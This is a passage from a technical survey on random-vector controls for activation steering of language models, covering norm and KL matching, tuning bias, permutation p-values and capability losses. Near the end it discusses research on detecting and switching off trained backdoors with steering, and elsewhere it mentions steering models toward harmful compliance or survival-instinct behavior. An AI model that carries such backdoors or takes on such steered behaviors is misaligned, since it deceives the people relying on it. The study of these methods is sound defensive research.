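Two vectors with the same coefficient change the activation by the same amount only if they have the same length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3-1.7B with three features at once by adding their unit vectors, and the sum had a length of 1.91. At a coefficient of −500, the sum therefore changed the activation by about as much as one feature or one random vector did at −1,000. They compared the sum, the single feature, and the random vector at these settings, where all three gave steered activations with about the same length and the same cosine with the original (0.64).

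Raw coefficients are even less comparable across models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average residual norm of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A vector of length 10 would have a relative strength of 0.29 in the Llama model and 0.006 in the Qwen model.

Relative strength corrects for this difference, but it depends on which tokens are averaged. In Qwen3-1.7B, the average residual-stream norm was about 1,577 for prompt tokens and about 840 for generated tokens, so a vector of length 1,000 had a relative strength of either 0.63 or 1.19. For two vectors at the same layer of the same model, matching relative strength is the same as matching norm, because both are added to the same residual stream.

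Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show how raw units can mislead in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* They built mean-difference vectors for concepts such as Paris, with neutral sentences as the contrast, and first used the raw vectors at a fixed layer and coefficient. Across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the raw vector's length varied between 0.12 and 0.27 of the residual norm, with no regular relation to model size. The effect on the probability of the concept's first token still grew steadily with model size, which made larger models look easier to steer.

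Wu and colleagues then set the strength as a fraction of the residual norm, scored the target concept against a control concept (such as Paris against Tokyo), and chose the layer and strength on some concepts and tested them on others. Steering still worked at every model size, but the effect no longer grew significantly with size. The slope was 0.31 per doubling, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate increase remains possible.

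Wu and colleagues found clear growth only when they used raw units, the first-token score and a fixed setting together. When they returned to raw units and a fixed setting but kept the new score, the slope was 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62, so raw units were only part of the problem.

Equal relative strength does not guarantee equal disturbance, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. KL matching measures the disturbance and adjusts the coefficient to equalize it. Luo and colleagues and Raj follow much the same procedure:

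1. Collect prompts unrelated to the behavior. Luo and colleagues keep a separate set of neutral prompts. Raj takes eight prompts from each of the six other behaviors, 48 in all.
2. Set a target for the off-target KL. Raj uses the KL that the concept vector causes at its chosen coefficient. Luo and colleagues fix a range of 0.09 to 0.11 in advance and scale the concept vector to it as well.
3. Draw a control vector, then find one coefficient that causes too little KL and another that causes too much.
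4. Narrow the interval between them until the KL is within 10% of the target.
5. Freeze the coefficient and run the behavior test.

Suppose the target KL is 0.10, and a random vector causes a KL of 0.036 at a coefficient of 4 and 0.144 at 8. The midpoint, 6, gives 0.081, which is too low. A coefficient of 7 then gives about 0.110, which is slightly too high, and 6.5 gives 0.095, which is close enough. The search does not use behavior scores, so the experimenter cannot tune the control, even by accident, to produce a weak or strong effect.

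KL matching ensures that a random vector leaves the plateau if the concept vector does, but the random vector may have to be much longer, which dilutes the original signal more. Raj ran both norm-matched and KL-matched controls.

The match also depends on the prompts and on how many tokens the measurement covers. Luo and colleagues average over 16 tokens, while Raj measures only the next token at the point where the model gives its answer. Two vectors with equal KL on neutral prompts may still disturb the model's output by different amounts on the behavior questions. The search for a match sometimes fails. Raj matched 94.7% of the control vectors overall but only 82.0% in Mistral 7B, and the unmatched vectors may differ from the matched ones.

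*SteeringSafety* (2025) describes a search that usually discards any vector with a KL above 0.1 on general instructions. This limit screens out severe disruption, but it does not match vectors on KL, so a concept vector at 0.09 could still be compared with a control at 0.01.

### Tuning for the concept vector only

Researchers usually try several layers and coefficients before they report a result. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes one such search. It first tests each combination of two layers and five coefficients on five questions. It keeps the combination that produces the strongest expression of the trait, provided the answers are coherent enough, and then tries finer steps of 0.1 around the best coefficient.

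If a researcher searches this way for the concept vector and then tests random vectors at the winning setting, the concept vector has two unfair advantages. The first is luck. Suppose a flattery vector is no better than a random vector, with a true score of 38 at each of 30 settings, and chance shifts each measured score by about 5 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of the 30 scores will average about 48. Random vectors at that setting will average 38, so the flattery vector will appear to be about 10 points better.

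The second advantage is that the researcher has chosen the layer and strength that suit the concept vector, and vectors differ in which settings work best for them.

Freezing the setting and testing it on new data removes the luck. In Raj's experiments, 109 settings chosen on validation questions had an average gain of 0.125 on those questions and 0.124 on new ones, so luck contributed very little. But Raj ran the random vectors only at settings chosen for the CAA vectors, so the comparison still favors the CAA vectors.

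Wu and colleagues went further and chose the setting using different concepts from the ones they tested. The selected layer was at about 80% of the depth of every model, whereas they had initially chosen two thirds. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues chose the layer by how well the pairs used to build the vector agreed with one another and the coefficient by KL, so no behavior score influenced either choice. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) tests whether similar geometric measures can predict where steering will succeed and so shorten the search. A layer chosen from the concept's own activations may still favor the concept vector.

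Giving every control vector the same search removes both advantages. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) does this for vectors built from different source texts, searching over layers and strengths separately for each condition and reporting the best accuracy. Picking the best score overstates accuracy, but it does so in the same way for all conditions. The same design would work with random vectors as one of the conditions, although searching 30 settings for each of 320 control vectors takes 9,600 runs.

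### How many random vectors are enough

Let $B$ be the number of control vectors and $b$ the number of exceedances, meaning controls that score at least as high as the concept vector. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{B+1}$$

The added 1 counts the concept vector itself. If the concept vector were another draw from the control family, its score would be equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ ranks. The probability of $b$ or fewer exceedances would then be $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

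Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, explain why the simpler fraction $b/B$ is wrong. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, it would count a result with zero or one exceedance as significant, which happens by chance in 2 out of 21 cases, or 9.5% of the time. The fraction can also equal zero, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple tests.

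*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains when the formula with the added 1 is exact. For sign-randomized vectors, the swaps must be valid under the null hypothesis, and no draw may repeat another or reproduce the original. Phipson and Smyth show that if repeats can occur, the formula gives p-values that are slightly too large. With 100 construction pairs, about $10^{30}$ swap patterns are possible, so repeats are not a practical concern.

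The number of draws sets a lower limit on the p-value. If the concept vector beats all 20 random vectors, the p-value is $1/21$, or 0.048. If one random vector beats the concept vector, the p-value rises to 0.095.

Testing against several control families gives more chances of a false positive, and correcting for this raises the smallest attainable p-value further. With three families, the Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match it. If the concept vector beats all $B$ controls in each of the three families, each adjusted p-value is $3/(B+1)$.

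| Draws per family | Lowest p-value, one family | Lowest p-value, three families with Holm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.143 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0297 |
| 320 | 0.0031 | 0.0093 |
| 999 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |

Luo and colleagues wanted adjusted p-values below 0.01. Their first run used 100 draws per family, too few to reach that threshold regardless of the vector's effect, so they used 320 for the main test. The p-value adjustment is stricter than necessary if the researcher claims success only when the vector outperforms all three families, since one lucky comparison would not be enough.

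A small number of draws can still be informative. Raj used 20 per family and treated the comparison with their spread as descriptive. Gao and colleagues used five, too few for a significant p-value, but reported how much the choice of draw mattered. With the original answer letters, their standardized effect averaged 4.94 and ranged from 4.84 to 5.06, depending on which random vector they subtracted. Five draws that agree this closely can give a good estimate of the average random effect, but they provide little information about how often a rare random vector would match the concept vector.

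More draws do not make up for too few test prompts. Extra draws give a better picture of the null distribution, while extra prompts make each vector's score more precise. With 100 questions, a flattery rate of 38% has a standard error of about 5 points. If the true rates of random vectors vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the measured rates will vary by nearly 6. A concept vector with a true rate of 45% would then stand only 1.2 standard deviations above the average random vector, however many random vectors the researcher drew. With 1,000 questions, the measured spread would shrink to about 3.4 points and the same vector would stand 2.1 standard deviations above the average. (This treats the answers as independent. The gain is smaller if all vectors find the same questions easy or hard.)

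*CogBias* (2026), a study of steering against cognitive biases, uses 100 norm-matched random vectors but only 50 test samples for each family of biases, so noise in the scores could hide a modest difference. Luo and colleagues likewise note that in a later experiment with 999 draws and 512 test items, the additional draws gave finer p-values but no more information about the items.

Generating more outputs also cannot make up for drawing too few random vectors. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* tests a single random direction, and the 95% confidence interval for the change at the highest strength runs from −12.85 to −2.66 percentage points. That interval reflects variation among the outputs for one vector, not among random vectors. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen began with five random vectors and extended the decisive comparison to 50, with 48 completions for each. Completions from the same vector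 share whatever is unusual about its direction, so the 2,400 completions are not 2,400 independent tests of what random vectors do.

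## Measured losses of fluency and capability

Steering a model to flatter more may also make it write worse and answer fewer questions correctly. There are at least three possible reasons. Any vector of the same size might disturb the model as much, the vector might point in a direction to which the model is unusually sensitive, or the concept itself might interfere with the task. For example, a model that keeps bringing up weddings will often fail to answer the question.

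Random vectors of equal strength separate the first source from the other two, but only if experimenters score them on fluency and capability as well as on the target behavior. Few studies have done this, so most of the evidence comes from concept vectors alone. Comparisons of KL divergence cannot replace these scores, because KL divergence measures how far a model's predictions moved, not whether they became worse.

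### Losses at increasing strength

Coherence can fall sharply over a narrow range of coefficients. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports coherence scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for 313 answers under steering with mean-difference vectors. All 313 answers scored above 50 at a coefficient of 1, but only 63 did at a coefficient of 3, and only 4 at a coefficient of 5. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that increasing the coefficient of a vector for "evil" also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

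Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) gave an early hint that such losses are common to steering in general. It steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 autoencoder features related to social bias or political ideology, at nine strengths between −20 and 20. For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy changed little between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Results on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, were similar.

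The features' shared limit makes more sense if the loss comes mainly from the size of the push. If their meanings caused the damage, one would expect features for gender bias, abortion and political neutrality to have different limits. But Anthropic's comparison included no random vectors. The 29 features came from the same autoencoder and covered related subjects, so the model may be similarly sensitive to all of them and less sensitive to random directions. The test also used only nine strengths over a span of 40, an average of 5 apart, so one feature could start to do harm at 6 and another at 9 without any visible difference. Sampling only 10 answers per question added noise that could hide small losses.

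Steering had side effects even within the shared range of −5 to 5, where a feature for awareness of gender bias also raised the score for age bias by 13%. These side effects varied from feature to feature, unlike the loss of accuracy at the extremes.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later found in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that the usable range differs between concepts. They searched all layers and nine coefficients from 0.5 to 4.5. Some concepts worked well at many neighboring settings, while for others a small change in layer or coefficient sharply lowered the steering score. This does not directly contradict Anthropic's result. Fluent text can still score low if the concept is too weak in it, and the same coefficient can give vectors of different lengths for different concepts.

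Reversing a vector is a better test of direction, because a vector and its negation have the same length. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that coherence in Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at smaller coefficients, and more steeply, when steering induced an extreme persona than when it pushed toward neutral behavior. Part of the asymmetry may be geometric, since a vector and its negation rotate an activation equally only if they are perpendicular to it. Perplexity did not fully reflect the asymmetry, and a test of instruction following did not detect the early breakdowns. Comparing concept and random vectors on perplexity alone could therefore miss a difference in coherence.

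### Angle and length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Georgii Aparin and Tatiana Gaintseva varied the two separately. They replaced each activation of length $r$ with

$$y=\beta r\left(\gamma\,s+\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\;w\right)$$

where $s$ is the concept vector scaled to length 1, and $w$ is a vector of length 1 along the part of the original activation that is perpendicular to $s$. The number $\gamma$ is the cosine between the steered activation and the concept vector, so it sets the angle. The number $\beta$ multiplies the length.

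The experiments covered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steered toward truthfulness, positive sentiment or non-toxic text at three quarters of their depth. The table gives the average perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages as a multiple of the unsteered value. The second column shows the relative strength at which plain addition would reach the same angle, for an activation that starts perpendicular to the concept vector.

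| Cosine $\gamma$ | Equivalent relative strength | $\beta=0.9$ | $\beta=1.0$ | $\beta=1.1$ | $\beta=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

The activation's angle affected perplexity far more than its length did. At the original length, turning the activation from a cosine of 0.1 to 0.7 raised perplexity from 1.1 to about 152 times its unsteered value. Extra length lowered perplexity at strong settings. At a cosine of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer cut it from about 152 to 84 times the unsteered value, and the longest activations had the lowest perplexity in all 70 test runs.

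Length had little effect on the target measures, such as the share of continuations with positive sentiment. At a cosine of 0.7, the average gain on these measures was 3.5 percentage points at the original length and 4.8 at $\beta=1.2$. At the smaller angles, the gains at the four lengths differed by at most 1.2 points. Very strong steering was counterproductive even for the target, since raising the cosine from 0.5 to 0.7 at the original length cut the average gain from 6.7 to 3.5 points. It also multiplied perplexity by 19.

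Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for information other than the concept. This is hard to reconcile with normalization, which gives the next block the same input at every $\beta$. If later layers respond badly to an unusual activation, lengthening it would make what they add to the residual stream relatively smaller, which might explain the lower perplexity.

The benefit of extra length also depended on the steering method. With plain addition and one coefficient for all tokens, restoring the activations' original length made little difference to perplexity. Rotating every token's activation by a fixed angle, with the same average cosine and the length preserved, raised perplexity much more than addition did at high strengths. Interventions with the same average cosine and length can therefore do different amounts of damage, because they distribute the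 change differently over the tokens.

These results concern rotation toward a concept. In a supplementary experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva compared rotations of equal size toward different directions, which is close to a norm-matched control for fluency. They took steered activations and rotated the part perpendicular to the concept vector toward a further direction, which was random, a principal component, or a concept vector from another dataset. This kept each activation's length and its cosine with the concept vector fixed. A rotation of 0.2 radians, about 11°, moves the activation by at most a fifth of its length. The table gives perplexity relative to the steered activation before this extra rotation, for positive and negative angles.

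| Further direction | Model–dataset combinations | 0.1 radians | 0.2 radians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 1.03 and 1.06 | 1.15 and 1.21 |
| Concept from another dataset | 4 | 1.05 and 1.06 | 1.20 and 1.23 |
| Principal component | 2 | 1.09 and 1.07 | 1.43 and 1.32 |

At 0.2 radians, perplexity rose by an average of 18% for random directions, 22% for other concepts and 38% for principal components. There were too few cases for the difference between random directions and other concepts to mean much. The result for principal components suggests that direction matters more where activations vary most, but it also comes from only two cases. A good part of the damage at this size seems to be generic, but the experiment tested small additions to an existing intervention, not concept and random vectors at full steering strength.

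The method in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses statistics of real activations to estimate how disruptive it is to move an activation in each direction. Among all interventions that preserve the activation's length and reach a chosen alignment with the steering vector, it picks the least disruptive one. The paper reports a better trade-off between steering and capability, which the method could not achieve if damage depended only on how far an activation moves.

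### Damage from random directions and from prompts

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, compared how much "brain damage", as they call it, concept and random directions cause. They steered models toward one task and measured the change in accuracy on 11 tasks. When the target was step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, concept directions did less damage than random ones. When the target was refusing unsafe requests or complying with harmful ones, the result varied between models.

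The random and concept directions did not have equal strength. For each direction, the method learns a separate coefficient for each token and layer from ten example answers. A random direction may need larger coefficients to produce the same behavior, in which case the extra damage reflects the added strength. The training also turns a random direction into a working steering vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, random directions with learned coefficients reached an average accuracy of 72.4% on the target tasks, compared with 86.5% for concept directions. With a single fixed coefficient, the averages were 32.0% for random directions and 65.1% for concept directions. The experiment therefore compares the side effects of two trained interventions and provides little evidence about the damage from an arbitrary vector of a given size.

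The measured loss also depended on the test. Hsu and colleagues found that steering barely reduced performance on general instructions, whatever the target task, but could reduce it considerably on specialized tasks. A comparison that used only general instructions might therefore show no damage from either kind of vector.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, the broadest survey of side effects. They averaged the losses on 11 measures of fluency, knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and safety. For methods with adjustable strength, these losses generally grew with the intended effect. The survey includes a sign-randomized control, which is the difference between the means of two random groups of the training examples, and plots the control's results at each strength. The main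 comparison, however, is between steering and prompting.

Prompting is a useful control for the third source of damage because it introduces the concept without adding a vector. On the 2-billion-parameter model, judges rated concept expression, relevance and fluency from 0 to 2. A prompt written for each concept raised concept expression by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. A cruder fixed prompt raised concept expression by 0.77 and lowered relevance by 0.30 and fluency by 0.02. A mean-difference vector raised concept expression by 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26.

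Working an unrelated concept into an answer could thus plausibly make the answer less relevant. But the prompts expressed the concept far more strongly and left fluency almost intact, so the loss of fluency must come from how the vector acts on the model, not from including the concept. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the vector's size from that of its direction.

The same vector at the same strength also reduced fluency more on some inputs than on others. When Yang and colleagues gave the model instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the mean-difference vector's average fluency loss rose to 0.58, while the gain in concept expression stayed at 0.31. A random control therefore needs to run on the same texts as the concept vector.

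At low strengths, steering sometimes improved MMLU accuracy on the smaller model. For some methods, reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the concept interacts with the capability, because a generic effect of weak disturbance should not depend on the sign. This reasoning applies only to the small gains at low strengths, so the much larger losses at high strengths could still be generic.

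### Behavior and capability at the same settings

Raj measured behavior and capability at the same frozen settings, and also tested control vectors at those settings. The study covers Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and seven behaviors: flattery, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. For each behavior, Raj chose the layer solely by the size of the behavioral effect, then looked for the coefficient that gave the largest gain while keeping losses within a limit.

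The limit on lost accuracy was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the likely continuation of a passage). A coefficient qualified only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the limit on all three. Four models, seven behaviors, two steering directions and three limits make 168 combinations. Some of these had no usable coefficient and others shared one, which left 109 distinct settings.

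Raj then tested the frozen settings on new questions:

| Allowed loss | Settings with a nonzero coefficient | Behavioral effect held up | Behavior and capability both held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 23 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 48 | 40 |

With a limit of 5 points, all 56 settings had a nonzero coefficient, and 43 passed on both behavior and capability. At the strictest limit, the settings failed mostly on capability, although Raj notes that sampling error alone can exceed a limit that tight.

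Raj ran 20 vectors from each of three control families at all 109 settings to test whether the behavioral effects were specific. The score is the change in the probability of the answer that shows the behavior, positive when the probability moves in the intended direction. The CAA vectors had a mean score of 0.124 (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144).

| Control family | Mean gain of the controls | Settings where CAA exceeded their 97.5th percentile |
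|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched, isotropic | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Sign-randomized | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| KL-matched, isotropic | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

Opposite effects can cancel out in these means, so the last column, which reflects the spread, is better evidence. Sign-randomized vectors were the strongest control, probably because some of them resemble the concept vector. In Llama 3.1, CAA exceeded their 97.5th percentile at only 17 of 32 settings. Even so, neither the norm of the CAA vectors nor their off-target KL can explain most of the behavioral gains.

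Raj also tested the settings for the 3-point limit on two benchmarks that had not been used to choose the coefficients. On average, perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.6%, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 percentage points. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, so the average drop amounts to six or seven more wrong answers per setting, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. Still, the average drop is much larger than the loss the limit allowed on the multiple-choice tests. This may be because a math solution takes many steps, and an error in any of them can make the answer wrong.

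The loss on WikiText-2 had a rank correlation of 0.82 with relative strength over all settings. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.56 in Llama 2 to 0.91 in Llama 3.1. For GSM8K, the overall correlation was 0.57. Since the settings cover seven behaviors, the strong correlation on WikiText-2 suggests that relative strength matters a good deal whatever the behavior. But Raj did not assign strengths independently of damage. A vector that quickly lowered MMLU accuracy would have received a smaller coefficient, which could distort the correlation.

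Some failures occurred only with particular vectors. When Raj let the models write free-form answers about flattery, refusal and hallucination, a few answers had still not ended after 4,096 tokens. All of them came from Llama 3.1, which failed to finish 7 of 24 answers when steered against refusal and 5 of 24 when steered toward hallucination. No other steered condition had this problem. The direction of the vectors may have caused it, but the settings also differed in strength, so the comparison does not show which was responsible.

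Raj tested control vectors at the same strengths but scored them only on the target behavior. The study therefore shows that the behavioral gains were specific to the CAA vectors and that these vectors reduced fluency and accuracy, but not how much of that damage any vector of the same norm would have caused. If norm-matched random vectors had also raised perplexity by about 6%, the size of the perturbation could account for nearly all of the increase. If they had raised it by 1%, most of the increase would have come from the directions of the CAA vectors. The behavioral scores in the table are compatible with either result.

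Scoring the existing random vectors on WikiText-2 and GSM8K would narrow this down, but the comparison would favor the CAA vectors because Raj chose their coefficients to limit losses of capability. A fairer comparison would set the steering strengths before measuring any capability, then score both kinds of vector on the same texts and questions.

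## Behavior experiments with random vectors of equal size

Experimenters have tested random vectors on behavior far more often than on capability, and the results conflict. In Raj's experiments, CAA vectors clearly outperformed norm-matched random vectors in 105 of 109 settings. In other experiments, a random vector changed the behavior more than subtracting the concept vector did, or worked as well as the concept vector.

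### Random vectors with little or no effect

A vector for explaining things by analogy gave one of the clearest separations from random vectors. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, computed it as the difference between a model's mean activations on prompts that asked for an analogy and on prompts that asked for a literal explanation. A second language model graded each answer from 1 to 5 on the quality of its analogy, its fluency, and how well it addressed the question. Xu combined the three grades with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any grade is low.

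The random control used Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 9-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. On 300 test questions with literal prompts, the combined score was 3.22 without steering and 3.94 with the analogy vector at a coefficient of 1. Analogy quality rose most, from 2.74 to 3.53. Random vectors of the same norm left the combined score at about 3.22 at coefficients from 0 to 2. On 30 topics across three models, human raters who did not know which answers were steered gave literal answers an average of 1.32 for analogy quality and steered answers 3.16.

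The length of the analogy vector therefore cannot explain its effect in Gemma. The random vectors left fluency and relevance intact, since damage to either would have lowered the combined score, but the analogy vector made the output collapse at coefficients of 1.5 and above. The random vectors probably disturbed the model much less than the analogy vector did, so the experiment shows little about the effect of an equally disruptive random vector, which KL matching would test.

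Comparing the vector with random ones also could not have revealed a flaw that Xu found by other means. About 10% of the original vector's norm came from the direction for the word "Imagine", a common opening for an analogy, and at coefficients above 2 this component overwhelmed the rest. Xu removed it before running the main tests. Random vectors contain almost none of this component, so the flawed vector would also have outperformed them.

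Six other instruction-tuned models were tested without a random control. Their gains ranged from 0.15 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.81 in Qwen-2.5-14B. A random baseline would have been most useful for Llama-3.1-8B, where even a small generic effect could account for much of the gain.

*Genesis Steering* (2026) reports a wider gap, which appeared only as the strength increased. At the lowest of four strengths, vectors built from training data and a random direction both had a success rate of 0%. The rates for the vectors built from training data rose to 10–16% and 66–80% at the next two strengths and 87–98% at the highest, while the random direction never exceeded 1%.

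### Random vectors that move the score

Many chat models add disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" when a user asks about their nature. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) built a vector by subtracting a model's average activation when it gave no disclaimer from its average when it gave one. He added this vector at the middle layer for every generated token, with a coefficient of 2, and compared its effect with that of one random vector of the same norm. The table gives the percentage of answers with a disclaimer.

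| Model | Unsteered | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 70 | 25 | Little change |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75 | 90 | 65 | Little change |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40 | 70 | 30 | About 15 |

The disclaimer vector and the random vector have clearly different effects in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, subtracting the disclaimer vector lowered the disclaimer rate by 10 percentage points relative to the unsteered model, but the random vector lowered it by 25. The rate was therefore 15 points higher with subtraction than with the random vector.

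Maczan argues that the drop cannot simply mean that any large vector perturbs Qwen, because the two vectors had equal norms. But equal norms show only that the random vector wasn't longer than the disclaimer vector. Most vectors of that length might still suppress disclaimers. If so, the disclaimer vector also had to offset that suppression, and its true contribution was closer to 55 points than to 30.

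Alternatively, this particular random vector may have happened to affect disclaimers. The disclaimer vector's results favor this explanation. Adding the disclaimer vector raised the rate by 30 points and subtracting it lowered the rate by 10, so the part of the effect that did not depend on the sign was an increase of about 10 points. A strong general pull would have made that part negative. Subtracting the random vector would help distinguish the two explanations, since a general pull would lower the rate again, while a chance alignment should raise it. Testing more random vectors would help even more.

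*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* gives more detail about a random vector that changed the model's behavior. The experimenters trained a probe to predict from OLMo-3.1-32B's activations whether the next event in a story would be social, meaning it would change a relationship or a social structure. They turned the probe's weights into a steering vector and compared it with one random vector of the same length, perpendicular to the probe vector. Each condition had 100 stories at each strength, measured in standard deviations of real activations along the probe direction. Without steering, about 40% of events were social. The table shows changes in that share, in percentage points.

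| Strength | Random, vs. unsteered | Probe vector added, vs. unsteered | Added, vs. random | Subtracted, vs. unsteered | Subtracted, vs. random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −3.1 | +3.6 | +6.7 | −13.7 | −10.6 |
| 16 | −6.6 | +17.1 | +23.7 | −24.4 | −17.8 |
| 32 | −7.8 | +26.1 | +33.9 | −32.7 | −24.9 |

The probe vector beat the random vector in both directions at all three strengths. Comparing it only with the unsteered model would have been misleading. At strength 8, the gain from adding the probe vector was statistically significant against the random vector but not against the unsteered model. At strength 16, subtraction looked 37% more effective when compared with the unsteered model than with the random vector. The probe vector also looked better at removing social events than at adding them when compared with the unsteered model, but better at adding them when compared with the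 random vector.

The random vector changed the stories without visibly damaging them. At strength 16, the annotating model flagged none of the 100 stories steered with the random vector as incoherent. These stories averaged about as many events as unsteered stories (9.0 versus 9.1) but fewer social events (2.9 versus 3.6).

The random vector is also an imperfect baseline. The part of the probe vector's effect that did not depend on its sign was −3.6 points at strength 16 and −3.3 at strength 32, about half the drop from the random vector. The part that reversed with the sign was 20.7 points at strength 16 and 29.4 at strength 32, between the estimates from the two baselines.

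### Random directions with recognizable themes

These experiments measured one chosen behavior. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, instead asked what, if anything, steering with a given vector changes. They studied autoencoder features in Gemma-3-4B-IT that were active when the model answered as its usual assistant, played an assigned persona or told a story.

They put each vector through the same procedure:

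1. Steer on 12 prompts, with positive and negative coefficients and three samples for each, which gives 72 outputs.
2. Divide the outputs into six groups of 12 by type of prompt and sign of the coefficient.
3. Have a language model describe the most consistent change in each group and mark the outputs that show it.
4. Keep the vector if at least 10 of the 12 outputs show the effect in at least two groups.
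5. Inspect the outputs by hand and label the effect.

The control used 50 isotropic random vectors at each of three layers. Each vector's length was based on a peak activation sampled from the real features, so the random and feature vectors had similar lengths overall. The table gives the results for vectors that passed the fourth step. "Indistinct" covers effects that varied too much between groups, or were too weak, to fit another label.

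| Layer | Random vectors that passed | Indistinct, random | Indistinct, features | Literary style, random | Literary style, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 of 50 | 69% | 26% | 0% | 25% |
| 17 | 30 of 50 | 77% | 26% | 3% | 16% |
| 22 | 20 of 50 | 85% | 21% | 0% | 15% |

More than half of the random vectors had an effect consistent enough to pass, but most of those effects were indistinct. Based on the percentages, about 21 of the 150 random vectors (14%) had a recognizable effect. Some made the text "melancholic", "soft" or "atmospheric", and others introduced themes such as burdens or simplification. A researcher who found one of these directions by another method might easily have named it a melancholy vector. At layer 9, effects on tone were slightly more common among the random vectors that passed (8%) than among the features (5%).

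The comparison favors the features because Danilov and colleagues had already selected them for being active in the relevant settings and for differing between those settings. The random vectors went through only the steering steps. The gap therefore includes both any general advantage of autoencoder features and the advantage of choosing relevant ones. Testing random features from the same autoencoder would help separate the two.

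None of the random vectors had what the study calls an Assistant-inducing effect, such as making a role-playing persona offer help or describe itself as an AI. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a large enough perturbation does not produce these effects by itself. But the effects were also rare among the selected features, at 8 of 108, 5 of 225 and 2 of 196 in the three layers. If the random vectors that passed had the same rates, only three or four cases would be expected among the 86, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2.6%. Nearly all of that evidence comes from layer 9, because the expected number of cases at the two later layers was below one.

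A separate experiment measured how far certain features moved the model's activations along the axis from its usual assistant toward its personas. Any vector with a positive cosine to that axis automatically moves activations along it, so Danilov and colleagues tested 40 random autoencoder features, fitted a line that predicted the shift from the cosine, and counted only the movement beyond the prediction.

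Some features produced assistant-like speech when steered negatively and literary style when steered positively. Most of their p-values, calculated from variation across 40 prompts, were below one in a million. Measured against the spread among random features, the effects at each feature's best layer were between 1.0 and 3.7 standard deviations. If that spread is roughly normal, about one in six random features would match or exceed an effect of 1.0. The small p-values therefore show that a feature's effect is reliable across prompts, but not that it is unusual compared with random features.

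### A concept vector that did no better than random

A backdoor is a hidden behavior trained into a model that appears when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used steering to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction responsible for refusals. Whoever modified such a model could also have added a backdoor.

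Researchers built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in probes for detecting backdoored models. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model would not know the trigger. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model.

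If Harabor and colleagues had compared the probe direction only with the unsteered model, they might have credited that direction whenever a backdoor failed under steering. A probe finds a direction that predicts the behavior, but the model may produce the behavior through other directions.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. This matters for judging whether a backdoor is gone, because a model that can no longer write coherently may also be unable to carry out its hidden behavior. Someone relying on a multiple-choice test could then conclude that steering had removed the backdoor with little damage to the model.

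### Strength

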